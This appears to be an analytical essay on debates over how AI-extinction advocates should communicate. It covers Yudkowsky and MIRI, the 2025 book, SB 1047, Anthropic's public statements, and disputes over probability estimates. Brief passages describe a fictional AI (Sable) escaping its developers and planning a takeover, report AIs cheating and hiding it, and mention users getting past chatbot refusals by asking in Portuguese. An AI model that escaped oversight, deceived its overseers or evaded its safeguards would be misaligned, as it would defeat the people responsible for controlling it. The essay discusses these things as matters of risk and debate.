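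The last difference is less solid than it looks. The participant who described the fear of gaffes admired the paper's candor but complained that its authors kept presenting what they wanted as inevitable. "States will sabotage each other" is phrased as a forecast but can still encourage sabotage, so an author who writes this way gets much of the effect of a recommendation with little of the blame.

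*Superintelligence Strategy* also drew criticism. The LessWrong post *Superintelligence Strategy a pragmatic path to doom* faulted it for treating what amounted to a "Hot War" as normal while dismissing a peaceful moratorium. Hendrycks and Khoja were still answering objections to MAIM in September 2025, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

So the comparison cannot settle how much of the 2023 reaction was due to wording, author or timing. It does rule out the strong claim that any mention of bombing data centers excludes an author from serious discussion. The authors also distance themselves from other camps, closing with a paragraph that rejects the outlooks of both "doomers", who think catastrophe is a foregone conclusion, and people who ignore the danger. If they expected officials to confuse them with Yudkowsky, that paragraph was apparently enough to deal with the problem.

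### The fear of shared damage, two years on

One contributor to the 2025 discussion had shared the fear in 2023 but was still critical of the essay. In this person's view, Yudkowsky's proposal resembled the later escalation ladder in broad outline, but he had given officials no sign that he understood how large an undertaking it was. The contributor listed many practical details missing from the essay, including how countries would reach an agreement and what the world would lose by giving up better AI.

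Detail matters to officials because they rarely have the time or inclination to judge an argument from first principles about minds that do not yet exist. They look for evidence they can point to, or for experts who agree. If the contributor had held Yudkowsky's beliefs, they would have concentrated on tests that show dangerous abilities in existing models, used them to convince technical people, and then taken that agreement to governments. Another LessWrong commenter thought Yudkowsky should have worked out a detailed proposal with policy experts before addressing millions of lay readers.

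However, an essay can fail to persuade officials without lowering their opinion of other advocates. In 2023 the contributor had worried that the essay would look bad for "safety as a whole", but by 2025 they had changed their mind. They now thought concern about AI was so common and varied that the people who voiced it had their own standing with different audiences. PauseAI, Yudkowsky and Hendrycks could each make their own case and openly disagree with the others. The contributor thought the community should have expected this and welcomed it earlier.

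The contributor applied the same lesson to effective altruism, arguing that its members had come to see their reputation as something everyone benefited from and had to maintain, and so believed that people should have a veto over what others said and did. The contributor considered this part of what had gone wrong with the movement, and thought it was fine that Yudkowsky had written the essay, even if it was hardly the best possible strategy.

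Someone who once held a fear and dropped it is a better witness than someone who never felt it, though this is still one person's impression. The contributor also saw an exception in Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, which was a central point through which damage to one group's reputation could still reach the others. Organizations that depend on the same donor have reason to worry about each other's statements, however much their opinions differ.

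Without a veto, a colleague who thinks a sentence will backfire can still tell the author so or publish a disagreement. But the shared-reputation argument implies that authors should stay silent about a conclusion they hold because of other people's guesses about an audience that none of them has surveyed.

### The 2025 book and the campaign against "doomers"

Yudkowsky and Soares's book tested the argument again, because it repeated the demand for a shutdown and the willingness to bomb data centers. Some outsiders treated the pair as spokesmen for everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on behalf of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work and whose critics say it will destroy the world. They admitted that "no single text" unites the safety community, but they took Yudkowsky as its central figure and spent their essay answering his and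 Soares's book. This supports the argument's first premise quite well. Even readers who know that the community's members disagree need someone to respond to, and they tend to choose its most famous member.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* was written by someone who had assumed that tech companies were unlikely to kill everyone because doing so would not be profitable. The book left the reviewer unconvinced but more worried than before, and with the impression that its authors were "entirely sincere". A blunt demand can earn trust that a careful one does not, at least from readers who suspect everyone in the field of selling something.

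In 2023, critics had wanted Yudkowsky to hold back for the sake of the group, but in 2025 the pressure for a united front fell on his critics. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, had published objections to the book, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill responded that some of the complaints were fair. Many readers did not know his broader views, so he was happy to add that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. But he objected to a mood on Twitter that people "should be uniting rather than disagreeing". Evidently, either side can appeal to a shared reputation when it wants the other to keep quiet. MacAskill's public disagreement was also what the LessWrong contributor had recommended, because it showed outsiders that a person could fear AI and still reject the book.

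The 2026 campaign against "doomers" looks at first like the outcome people had feared. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections, had applied the label to the whole safety community. The super PACs' backers include Meta, OpenAI and tech figures allied with President Trump. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has started his own super PAC, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI.

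These opponents clearly judge the community as one group, but they have money at stake and would gain from lumping everyone together whatever Yudkowsky had written. They accuse the community of holding back American progress and of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. The second accusation hardly fits Yudkowsky, who wants Anthropic's training runs shut down along with everyone else's. It draws on the fact that the company's early investors include Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who are also the safety movement's most influential donors. On this charge, the moderates who work with AI companies are a liability to the advocates of a halt, rather than the reverse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of its safety practices, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the labs, but thought many of them risked being "too cozy" with AI companies.

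Sacks's complaint also weighs against the second premise. If the warnings had discredited the people who gave them, consumers would have ignored the warnings, and Sacks would have had little to complain about. Some allies from outside the community also seem to distinguish among its members. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders recently endorsed a shared declaration on AI, alongside labor unions and a conservative think tank, even though not all of these allies hold the movement's most extreme fears.

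Among officials, however, the "doomer" label may have done harm. Merve Hickok, who leads the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy, said that policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to push back against. Hickok blamed the money pouring into the opposing camps. The essay may have helped the label stick, but an industry facing regulation had strong reason to look for one and would have done so however restrained advocates had been in 2023.

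## Saying the full demand or a more acceptable part of it

People who hold back for the sake of colleagues, or to keep a meeting in Washington, rarely have to lie. They can talk about a smaller danger or ask for a more modest law. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI think this is a serious mistake. They argue that people should say in public what danger they actually fear and what policy they want.

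People can be candid about the risk of extinction without being certain of it. A researcher who puts the chance at 10% and wants compulsory safety tests is candid if they say so. But a researcher who expects extinction and wants a worldwide halt is not being candid if they ask only for annual reports. Candor also doesn't require blunt wording. Yudkowsky could have mentioned sanctions before airstrikes and still stated his whole demand.

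A commenter on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy appreciated its honesty but disagreed with MIRI's position. The commenter replied just as directly that MIRI greatly overestimated the risk, that its arguments were too informal to justify shutting down a field, and that AI would most likely be very good for people alive today.

### What people deserve to hear

Yudkowsky gave two reasons for candor in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. People who hear about superintelligence and sensibly say "maybe we should not", he wrote, "deserve to hear, honestly, what it would take" to stop it. He also thought that so large a request could succeed only if policymakers realized that carrying on as usual would kill their own children. The first reason holds even if frankness makes officials stop listening, but the second does not.

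Yudkowsky told TIME's readers that insiders were talking about the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking she would not grow up. He argued that the time for "political chess" over a six-month pause had therefore passed. In the LessWrong thread on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a reader objected that insiders in general did not talk this way, and that the sentiment came from the partner of one insider whose view was extreme even among insiders. Another reader, who had felt the same about their own daughter for two years, thought the passage brought the public closer to the truth because most people had no idea how seriously experts took the danger. Yudkowsky's account of his own household was candid but not representative of the field.

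Some in the thread saw the essay as a desperate gamble. One was vaguely annoyed on behalf of other alignment teams because the essay would probably make their work harder. Another disagreed that it was a gamble, and thought that telling people nearly all the truth about something they care about was the obvious strategy after years of supposedly clever maneuvering had turned out badly. A third liked that the essay spelled out how huge the request was. Many users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, had suspected that the pause letter was an attempt by companies losing the race to gain an advantage. That motive is a less plausible explanation for a demand that every company stop.

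The harshest comment was that people who understood the risk had deceived the world without exactly lying, and that the wording of the pause letter continued the deception. Someone replied that the danger had never been secret. Elon Musk and Bill Gates had talked about it years earlier, and in 2016 an Obama administration report cited MIRI papers. But the same report said that experts did not expect general AI for decades at least, so a politician who had heard of the risk in 2016 had little reason to think it urgent.

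The economist Tyler Cowen took Yudkowsky's directness as a sign that he was not so intelligent, and concluded that people should rethink what intelligence is and what it is good for. Cowen presumably assumed that a shrewd person chooses words for their effect. Mowshowitz answered that if high intelligence means hiding one's true beliefs, Cowen should consider what that implies about highly intelligent AIs. The retort is good but leaves open whether directness works. Roon, a pseudonymous writer on Twitter, took the opposite view of the essay and looked down on people who thought the risk of doom was very high but would not say so openly.

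### How MIRI turned candor into a strategy

Gretta Duleba's 2024 strategy for MIRI extended Yudkowsky's practical argument. Policymakers build coalitions by trading concessions, so she expected them to weaken most laws meant to keep humanity alive until those laws were useless. They would pass and enforce strong enough laws, she wrote, "if and only if" they understood that their own children would otherwise die. She wanted to radically change which policies were considered politically acceptable, rather than shift the range incrementally.

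The "only if" comes from the TIME essay. The "if" is a much stronger claim, because an official can understand the danger and still keep racing. Vice President JD Vance had recently read *AI 2027*, a scenario that includes human extinction, when an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI were getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might carry on. An official in that position needs a way to verify that China has stopped, which a more vivid warning will not provide.

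Duleba gave three reasons for refusing to soften the message:

- Many organizations already took the pragmatic route, which left room for one that was completely candid.
- Audiences are numb to ordinary politics and can tell when someone is manipulating them.
- Most important, only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as a shutdown.

The argument about leaving room for MIRI supports a division of labor in which MIRI's bluntness is useful partly because others are diplomatic, so it does not imply that everyone should speak as MIRI does. The argument about drastic measures applies to anyone who wants a shutdown, but not to someone who sincerely wants only better testing.

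The strategy also contains a smaller request. Until governments are ready to shut AI down, MIRI asks them and the labs to install an "off-switch". Duleba meant plans, international controls on computing hardware and quick procedures that would let them halt dangerous development if they later decided to. This request differs from the compromise she had rejected because she stated the full aim in the same document, so readers could not mistake the off-switch for all that MIRI wanted. An organization can accept a partial measure and still be candid as long as it doesn't pretend to be satisfied with it.

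Duleba also said her team would not organize protests, although some staff joined them privately. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because the abilities that worried MIRI most could not be shown before it was too late. And it would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous; it wanted to "diversify the public face of MIRI" and was looking for another spokesperson.

It is tempting to read all this as a set of lessons from 2023, but the strategy never mentions the TIME essay.

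| Part of the 2024 strategy | Connection to 2023 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide shutdown as the aim | The essay makes the same demand |
| Officials must see that their own children would die | The essay makes the same argument |
| Using several channels, including op-eds | Duleba says MIRI had experimented with op-eds and found their effect hard to measure |
| Rejecting advice to be more diplomatic | People gave Duleba this advice after she joined in 2023, but whether they had the essay in mind is a guess |
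| The off-switch | The essay asks for controls on hardware, but any closer link is a guess |
| A spokesperson other than Yudkowsky | A reaction to the controversy is possible, but the stated reason is his limited time, energy and endurance |
| No protests | No visible link, and the stated reason is that organizing them does not suit MIRI's strengths |

The demand and the main argument clearly go back to the essay. There is little evidence that the choice to look for another spokesperson came from lessons learned, though it is the choice readers are most likely to explain that way.

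### Soares's case for courage

In June 2025, three months before the book came out, Soares went further in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, arguing that more people should say what they believe, "even (and perhaps especially)" those who work in AI policy. He called much of the community's communication cowardly, though a footnote limited the charge to its content. He acknowledged that listeners may resent arrogance or overconfidence.

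He argued that listeners take their cues from the speaker. They will treat belief in the extinction threat as shameful if you talk as though it is, and they are more likely to take the threat seriously if you treat it as serious and obvious. He thought speakers could be this confident because Nobel laureates, heads of AI labs and the most cited researchers share the concern. A speaker who meets a dismissive listener can ask what the listener knows that these people don't.

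Soares then argued that officials are readier for the message than advocates suppose. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest guest said only that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with bigger worries: that AI would start improving itself, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

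The dinner shows that at least one official was ahead of the advocates in the room, but not how many others are. Officials who agree to dine with people from AI safety are not a random sample, and some people had suggested to Soares that officials may tell their guests what they want to hear. Soares said he could not share all the details of such dinners.

Soares had better evidence in the advance praise for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. They also reached people such as the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry through distant personal connections, and most of this group gave solid endorsements. Soares also reported that few celebrities answered cold emails, and that most people in AI and most elected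 officials declined to comment. He wrote that the table of attempts "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall success rate.

This is decent evidence that a blunt book did not repel serious readers. It is weaker evidence that they support the policy, because a person can recommend a book as important without wanting a worldwide halt. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none had agreed to endorse it in public. Soares saw their silence as a sign of how much work remained. It could also mean that politicians, who are well placed to judge, still expected an endorsement to hurt them politically.

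His final claim was that the softened message does harm. Talking about a lesser danger uses up a meeting that could have covered the main one. It may also confuse officials about what the speaker wants, or make the speaker seem to be hiding something. An advocate who discusses only bioterrorism this year may also find it awkward to return next year and say that everyone will die.

### What the replies dispute

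One LessWrong commenter agreed with Soares about shame but did not believe the book's title. The commenter suggested that people state without apology the position they do have courage in, such as that there is a real threat to human existence and society should do more about it. Soares did not object to this. One of his own examples of courageous speech was a person who says that nobody should race to build superintelligence, but who is trying to build it anyway because they believe the next company would do worse. He objected to phrases such as "extreme risks", which let a speaker sound worried at one time and relaxed at another.

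Another critic thought the dinner was evidence about which beliefs officials accept, but not about how advocates should voice them. The critic also warned against treating a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so, and called the strong form of Soares's advice plainly false, since people in politics often do well to adapt their pitch to the listener. Soares answered that the problem went beyond the guests' timid manner, because they had replaced the danger that worried them with one they thought would be easier to accept, and so had lost the chance to discuss the first. He added that they were more outspoken at later meetings, and that the results seemed good to him.

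They also disagreed about why Washington had become more receptive. The critic credited almost all of the change to better AI. Soares said he had found congressional staff receptive in the summer of 2023, which was a large part of why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky. The dinner took place in late 2024, before advances by the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention in Washington. Soares agreed that the conversation changed markedly after DeepSeek, but he thought that stories about AIs cheating and hiding it had done at least as much as advances in ability, and that blunt advocates had caused a good part of the shift. Better AI, alarming tests and franker advocates all appeared within about two years, so a warm reception in 2025 cannot show how much each contributed.

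Soares thought that people who argue over whether the risk is 25% or 90% forget that they agree the race is reckless and ought to stop. A commenter at the lower end of that range replied that many versions of a stop could leave the world worse off, and that they could not honestly call for one without saying which version they wanted. They compared an unspecified call to that of the Iranian leftists who insisted that the Shah's regime must end. The leftists were right in a sense, but how it ended mattered a great deal.

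This objection is strong against a slogan but weaker against a detailed treaty. Someone in the same exchange pointed out a mistake on the cautious side. Many people privately wish AI development would stop but worry about a bad stop, and they end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive and that they prefer to continue. The commenter who had raised Iran admitted to sometimes doing this, and now tries to say more often that they wish people just wouldn't build it. The two sides nearly agreed on this. A candid person with this worry would say that a good stop would be best, and then explain which proposals look dangerous.

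*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for opening with something else. It cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. It also notes that federal policy has since removed barriers for the industry. Asking for rules that most people already wanted was evidently not enough to get them.

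### Would a franker SB 1047 have done better?

Both sides drew on SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies take some steps against catastrophic risks. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares described it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. That understates the bill, which would also have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, a small version of MIRI's off-switch.

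The bill's origins fit Soares's picture of politicians fairly well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, it began partly when someone asked a woman to explain AI risk to a state senator. She had not realized that states had senators, and she used the car ride to his office to work out what to say. A few months later, she heard that he had taken it to heart and was thinking hard about how to help.

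While supporters were drafting the bill, Soares advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for rules that could prevent it. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that this advice was dead wrong. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and that watering it down a little more might have saved it.

Soares drew the opposite conclusion from how national politicians talked about AI rules. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and Vance said it would entrench established companies. Soares took this to mean that the message had failed, because both men saw an ordinary young industry trying to write rules in its own favor. He thought listeners became suspicious when people who said they expected everyone to die asked for annual reports. The remarks by Cruz and Vance, as he quotes them,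 are about regulation in general, and he conceded that the evidence did not settle the disagreement. The friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, but remained unsure whether SB 1047 should have been bolder. Even if frankness works in 2025, it might not have worked two years earlier.

The critic who had questioned the dinner story told Soares that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack. The critic found it hard to name anyone who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it, and was sure that the AI companies and investors who lobbied for the veto would not have. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, one aimed openly at a danger that scientists and industry leaders had described, not the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that such a bill would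 be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he warned that this memory could be hindsight.

They were therefore partly arguing about different goals. The choice between a mild bill and an explicit extinction bill also depends heavily on how much the mild one would achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mild bill has a 50% chance of passing and would remove 1% of the danger, while the explicit bill has a 5% chance and would remove 20%. On average, the mild bill removes 0.5% of the danger and the explicit one 1%. But if the mild bill would remove 3%, its average rises to 1.5% and it becomes the better choice. The critic thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover. Soares thought its actual effect was somewhere between neutral and quite bad, since it may have hardened politicians in both parties against regulation and given the impression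 that paperwork could deal with the problem.

A bill explicitly about extinction would probably have had less chance of becoming law in California in 2024 than SB 1047 did. The legislature had already weakened SB 1047 and Newsom still vetoed it, and Soares seems to have expected a franker bill to be less likely to pass. Nobody introduced such a bill, so we can't tell from the fight over SB 1047 whether one would have done more for public understanding.

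### The argument over company candor in 2026

It is easy to accuse people of hiding their views, but the accusation is hard to check. Yudkowsky suspected that when effective altruists call the outcome of superintelligence hard to predict but worrying, they are thinking of what they can say "in polite company". An Open Philanthropy staff member who posts as lukeprog replied in *lukeprog's quick takes*, speaking personally, that their view since 2010 had been close to a milder version of Yudkowsky's warning. The milder version adds that the outcome is only probable and depends on present conditions. MIRI's staff have also mistaken disagreement for complacency. Rob Bensinger once thought William MacAskill was broadly content with the status quo, until Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, pointed out that MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important".

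In spring 2026 Bensinger made the accusation on Twitter, this time about the people around Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, and Open Philanthropy. He wrote that effective altruists tended to spin their statements instead of simply reporting their impressions, and to play down their fears to build influence for later. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that he had seen little of this. Amodei had publicly given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and wished the world had five to ten more years. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, had said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI. Alexander argued that these men did not believe a pause was the only hope, and that this was why they did not say so.

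Shlegeris thought Open Philanthropy's AI staff had been reasonably honest and that Bensinger had badly misdescribed them, but that parts of the description did fit Anthropic's leaders. He believed Amodei sincerely but wrongly considered a catastrophe from misaligned AI unlikely. If so, much of the quarrel is about the size of the risk rather than candor. Bensinger apologized for sloppy wording and for seeming to condemn everyone at Open Philanthropy.

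Bensinger did not withdraw his complaint about Anthropic, but restated it in a form that is harder to answer. He argued for judging the company by its average statement, weighted by how hard it tries to make people see it, because anyone can dig up an alarming quotation from Amodei. Amodei gave the 25% figure on a stage because someone asked, while Anthropic's front page carried no urgent warning. Few people outside the field would know that "really, really badly" could include the deaths of most of humanity. Bensinger also quoted Amodei telling lawmakers that the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" made them hard to address through policy, and that it might be best to practice on more immediate ones.

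The remark to lawmakers is Bensinger's best example because it doesn't depend on his own estimate of the danger. Amodei expects very powerful AI within a few years, so by his own account the risk is not distant. The test of average statements is fair in principle, but nobody has carried it out. Bensinger offered an invented company announcement, but a count of real ones would have been more useful.

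Amodei had set out his position in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. He wrote that it would be absurd to shrug off the dangers and that humanity needed to wake up. But he doubted that the United States and China could agree on an enforceable slowdown, and has preferred to deny China advanced chips so that the leading American companies would have room to be careful. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found major problems in the essay but thought it was good for readers who knew only the basics. He also found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, which counts somewhat against the idea that Amodei adjusts his views to suit the audience.

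In August 2026 Amodei rejected advice to run a glossy campaign about the benefits of AI, in a comment responding to complaints about how AI companies talk. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the comment on his blog. Amodei wrote that most people now think it deceptive to say that AI will cure cancer, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He thought critics should attack the companies for failing to deliver on their promises, instead of "all this stuff about messaging and marketing." This is a sensible answer to people who want more optimism from Anthropic, but it does not address Bensinger's view that the company should give the danger more prominence.

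Anthropic also has a financial reason to be careful about what it says. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI, both preparing to sell shares to the public, were struggling to balance safety research and public warnings against building models that would win over developers. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its offering in June. A warning of extinction might deter investors or persuade them that the product is extraordinarily powerful, so the offering does not by itself show whether a company would overstate or understate the risk.

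Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Bensinger quoted, wished Amodei would separate what a reasonable government should do, given the danger, from what Amodei recommends because political will is limited. Greenblatt guessed that Amodei would support very strong government action if the will existed. An executive who published both positions could keep lobbying for the milder law, and officials would know how far it fell short of what he thought necessary.

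## How confidently to predict extinction

A person can say exactly what they believe and still be too sure of it. Most critics of the messaging accept that Yudkowsky is sincere, but many doubt that anyone knows enough to predict extinction without adding "probably". The dispute is hard to follow because people on both sides run together three claims:

- Extinction is the *likely* result of building superintelligence with present methods.
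- Extinction is the *nearly certain* result.
- The risk is high enough to *justify a halt*.

A higher estimate of the risk of extinction doesn't always go with stronger support for a halt. Someone who puts the risk at 15% may want a halt, while someone who puts it at 60% may think a halt would fail.

### What the essay and the title assert

Yudkowsky made all three claims in TIME, and he moved from the milder prediction to the stronger one without saying so. Near the start, he wrote that he and many other researchers expect everyone's death to be the "most likely result" of building superhuman AI under anything like current circumstances. Someone who puts the chance at 55% could agree with that. But the essay ends with "If we go ahead on this everyone will die", which expresses certainty. He cited the other researchers only for the earlier statement, but a reader could easily think they agreed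 with the whole essay.

The book's title is a flat but conditional prediction. According to Reason, Yudkowsky and Soares write of the title, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." The thesis sentence that Kraus quotes from the book is narrower, covering only a superintelligence built with something like current techniques and understanding.

| Claim | TIME essay | Book's title |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is likely | Yes, near the start | Yes, since the stronger claim includes it |
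| Extinction is nearly certain | Yes, by the end | Yes |
| A halt is justified | Yes | Not stated |

The title also leaves open whether anyone will build "it". If we ignore other ways AI might kill people, the overall risk is a product:

P(AI kills everyone) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(everyone dies, if someone does)

When Yudkowsky told Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, he had to be at least 99.5% sure both that someone would build it and that it would be fatal, because the product of two probabilities cannot be larger than either one. The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers only the second claim. In a review for The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper was prepared to accept the title but bet against anyone succeeding. Piper guessed that the labs' current projects would produce AIs that are superhuman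 in some respects but far from superhuman in general.

### The 2023 argument about numbers

Soon after the essay appeared, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Yudkowsky's plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%, as the commenter believed most AI experts did. The commenter mainly feared that enforcing the ban could start a nuclear war. Rob Bensinger replied that even a 15% risk of extinction should make people far more afraid of AI than of nuclear war. Another commenter thought the proposed measures would be roughly proportionate to a 10 to 20% risk, and told critics to do the math before calling the measures senseless.

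A reader in the LessWrong thread on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* put the risk of extinction at about 1% and opposed the moratorium, partly because slower AI would delay treatments for aging and so cause between 100 million and 1 billion deaths. These figures can be used to estimate how high the risk must be to justify a halt. If a halt removed the whole risk, the expected number of lives saved would be 8 billion multiplied by that risk. The lives saved would equal the lives lost at a risk of 1.25% if the delay caused 100 million deaths, and at 12.5% if it caused a billion. If a halt removed only half the risk, the thresholds would be 2.5% and 25%. On these figures, a halt could be justified at a risk far below 50%, though not at 1%. Giving weight to future generations would lower all the thresholds.

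Someone replied to the same reader that 1% of 8 billion people is 80 million, which is enough to justify several decades of safety research. That is true, but funding research is a much smaller step than stopping AI.

David Mathers argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who know they are far more pessimistic than other experts should be cautious about extreme actions, even if they have already adjusted for the disagreement and still put the chance of extinction near 99%. Otherwise, he thought, somebody will keep taking drastic steps that most experts think harmful. He added that Yudkowsky was only recommending a policy, which is much less worrying because governments also listen to experts with more moderate views. This answers most of the objection to publishing the essay. But governments can more easily correct for an outlier's view if they know it is one, and Yudkowsky did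 not mention in TIME how unusual his confidence was.

A LessWrong commenter complained that no existing argument was rigorous enough to justify saying "everyone will die" without mentioning uncertainty. Another asked whether the first would say the same to companies and politicians who talk as if people will obviously survive the building of human-level AI. That is a fair test of consistency and a good reason to ask both sides how likely they think extinction is. The second commenter also agreed that Yudkowsky should have included some uncertainty.

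### Does near-certainty need a sudden jump?

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the essay's argument that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, and conclude that it will fail. Clara Collier objected in Asterisk that this assumes today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach researchers anything useful about it. She wrote that most people in the field expect the two to be similar enough for researchers to do useful work now at an acceptably low risk of disaster. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from the failures of each generation before they build the next. Yudkowsky told her that his case does not depend on a fast takeoff, a rapid leap from below human ability to far above it. She found it very hard to believe that doom was certain without some break of this kind.

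In his reply *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title), alignment researcher Max Harms (2025) compared the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers already have a lot of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but they get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid, and everyone dies if it fails. Harms thought Yudkowsky regards current work as relevant but insufficient. If a weaker AI tried to take over and failed, its developers would learn something, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

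The asteroid analogy shows why the first real attempt matters so much, but not how likely it is to fail. Engineers with only one attempt at deflecting an asteroid might have a 5% chance of success or a 70% chance. To conclude that extinction is nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that alignment will remain far too hard after years of practice on weaker systems.

Clara Collier made much the same point in the comments under Harms's post. She withdrew some of her wording about an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve themselves faster and faster, but kept the objection. She would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. She rejected the claim that present plans *will* fail, because she thought the arguments showed only that they might. She also doubted that any level of intelligence guarantees an AI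 victory, since the outcome depends on how people and other AIs respond. The biologists she had consulted were very skeptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in stories of such a victory without many slow real-world experiments.

Collier and another commenter then argued about Sable, the fictional AI whose takeover fills the middle of the book. Sable's developers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and in that time it works out how to escape. Collier saw this as the sudden jump in capability that the authors say their argument does not need. The commenter pointed out that AIs in the story had been having similar thoughts since 2024, and that Sable was the first one capable enough to act on them.

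The commenter's better argument was that safeguards have failed before. Companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. The commenter asked why developers would get it right next time. Collier found this more convincing than the story, but replied that many safeguards have worked, so past failures are a reason to be very careful and do not prove that failure is inevitable.

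Kraus names three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what will happen before anyone builds one. If extinction requires a bad answer to all three, being nearly certain of it takes much more evidence than calling it likely. Someone who thinks each bad answer is 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the risk of extinction at 0.8³, or about 51%, which is enough to call it likely. To reach 99%, they would have to be about 99.7% sure of each bad answer. At 50% each, the risk is 12.5%, which is still above the 10% that Scher and colleagues think would justify the agreement they propose.

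This multiplication works only for questions broad enough to cover every route to disaster. Gary Marcus applied it to the details of Sable's plan and concluded that so many improbable steps made the outcome very unlikely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that the AI in the story has backup plans and expects some of its moves to fail. If each of ten independent plans has a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 26%. An AI's plans would not be independent, since a single good defense might stop several of them, but Marcus's method clearly understates the danger.

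### Lower estimates and what they imply

Zach Robinson disagreed with the book on Twitter. He was chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. He welcomed the attention Yudkowsky and Soares were bringing to AI safety, but thought they were wrong about doom being "inevitable". He cited forecasts from 2022, in which AI researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at around 0.4 to 3%.

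These forecasts are weaker evidence against the book's title than they look, because they give the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, whereas the title is about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence. A forecaster who saw a 10% chance of anyone building it by then, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if they did, would also answer 3%. The forecasts also predate GPT-4. Robinson mentioned a study that found no correlation between accuracy on near-term questions and long-term forecasts. He used it to show that prediction is hard, but it is also a reason not to give superforecasters much extra weight on this question.

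Robinson argued that certainty of doom leads people to count AI's benefits as zero and distracts them from other dangers, such as authoritarian power grabs. He also acknowledged that most people would not accept a 3% chance, or even a 0.3% chance, of the people they love dying. A LessWrong commenter who shared his uncertainty about extinction found his conclusion strange. The commenter saw a choice between getting AI's benefits now at a high risk and getting them later at a much lower one, and thought a delay would also leave more time to deal with the other dangers.

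William MacAskill's estimate is higher. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he described the risk of an AI takeover as "high, but not extremely high", and gave a range of 1 to 40%, although his own figure on a podcast had been 1 to 10%. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his review, MacAskill thought the book's comparisons between AI training and evolution were quite bad and that its argument relied on a sudden jump in ability. He also praised the authors for saying plainly what they believe. Mowshowitz understood him to suggest that a cautious AI might settle for something like a salary instead of gambling on a takeover.

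MacAskill prefers to try everything that helps a little, including ways to slow AI down at the critical time. He asked how anyone could be so sure that these measures would fall short, even with help from AIs roughly as capable as people, and that only a global moratorium could make a real difference. A commenter asked in return how anyone could be confident enough in these measures to go without a moratorium. Neither kind of confidence seems justified. The commenter's question is a good argument for caution, but someone who doesn't know whether these measures will suffice can't justify predicting extinction with near-certainty.

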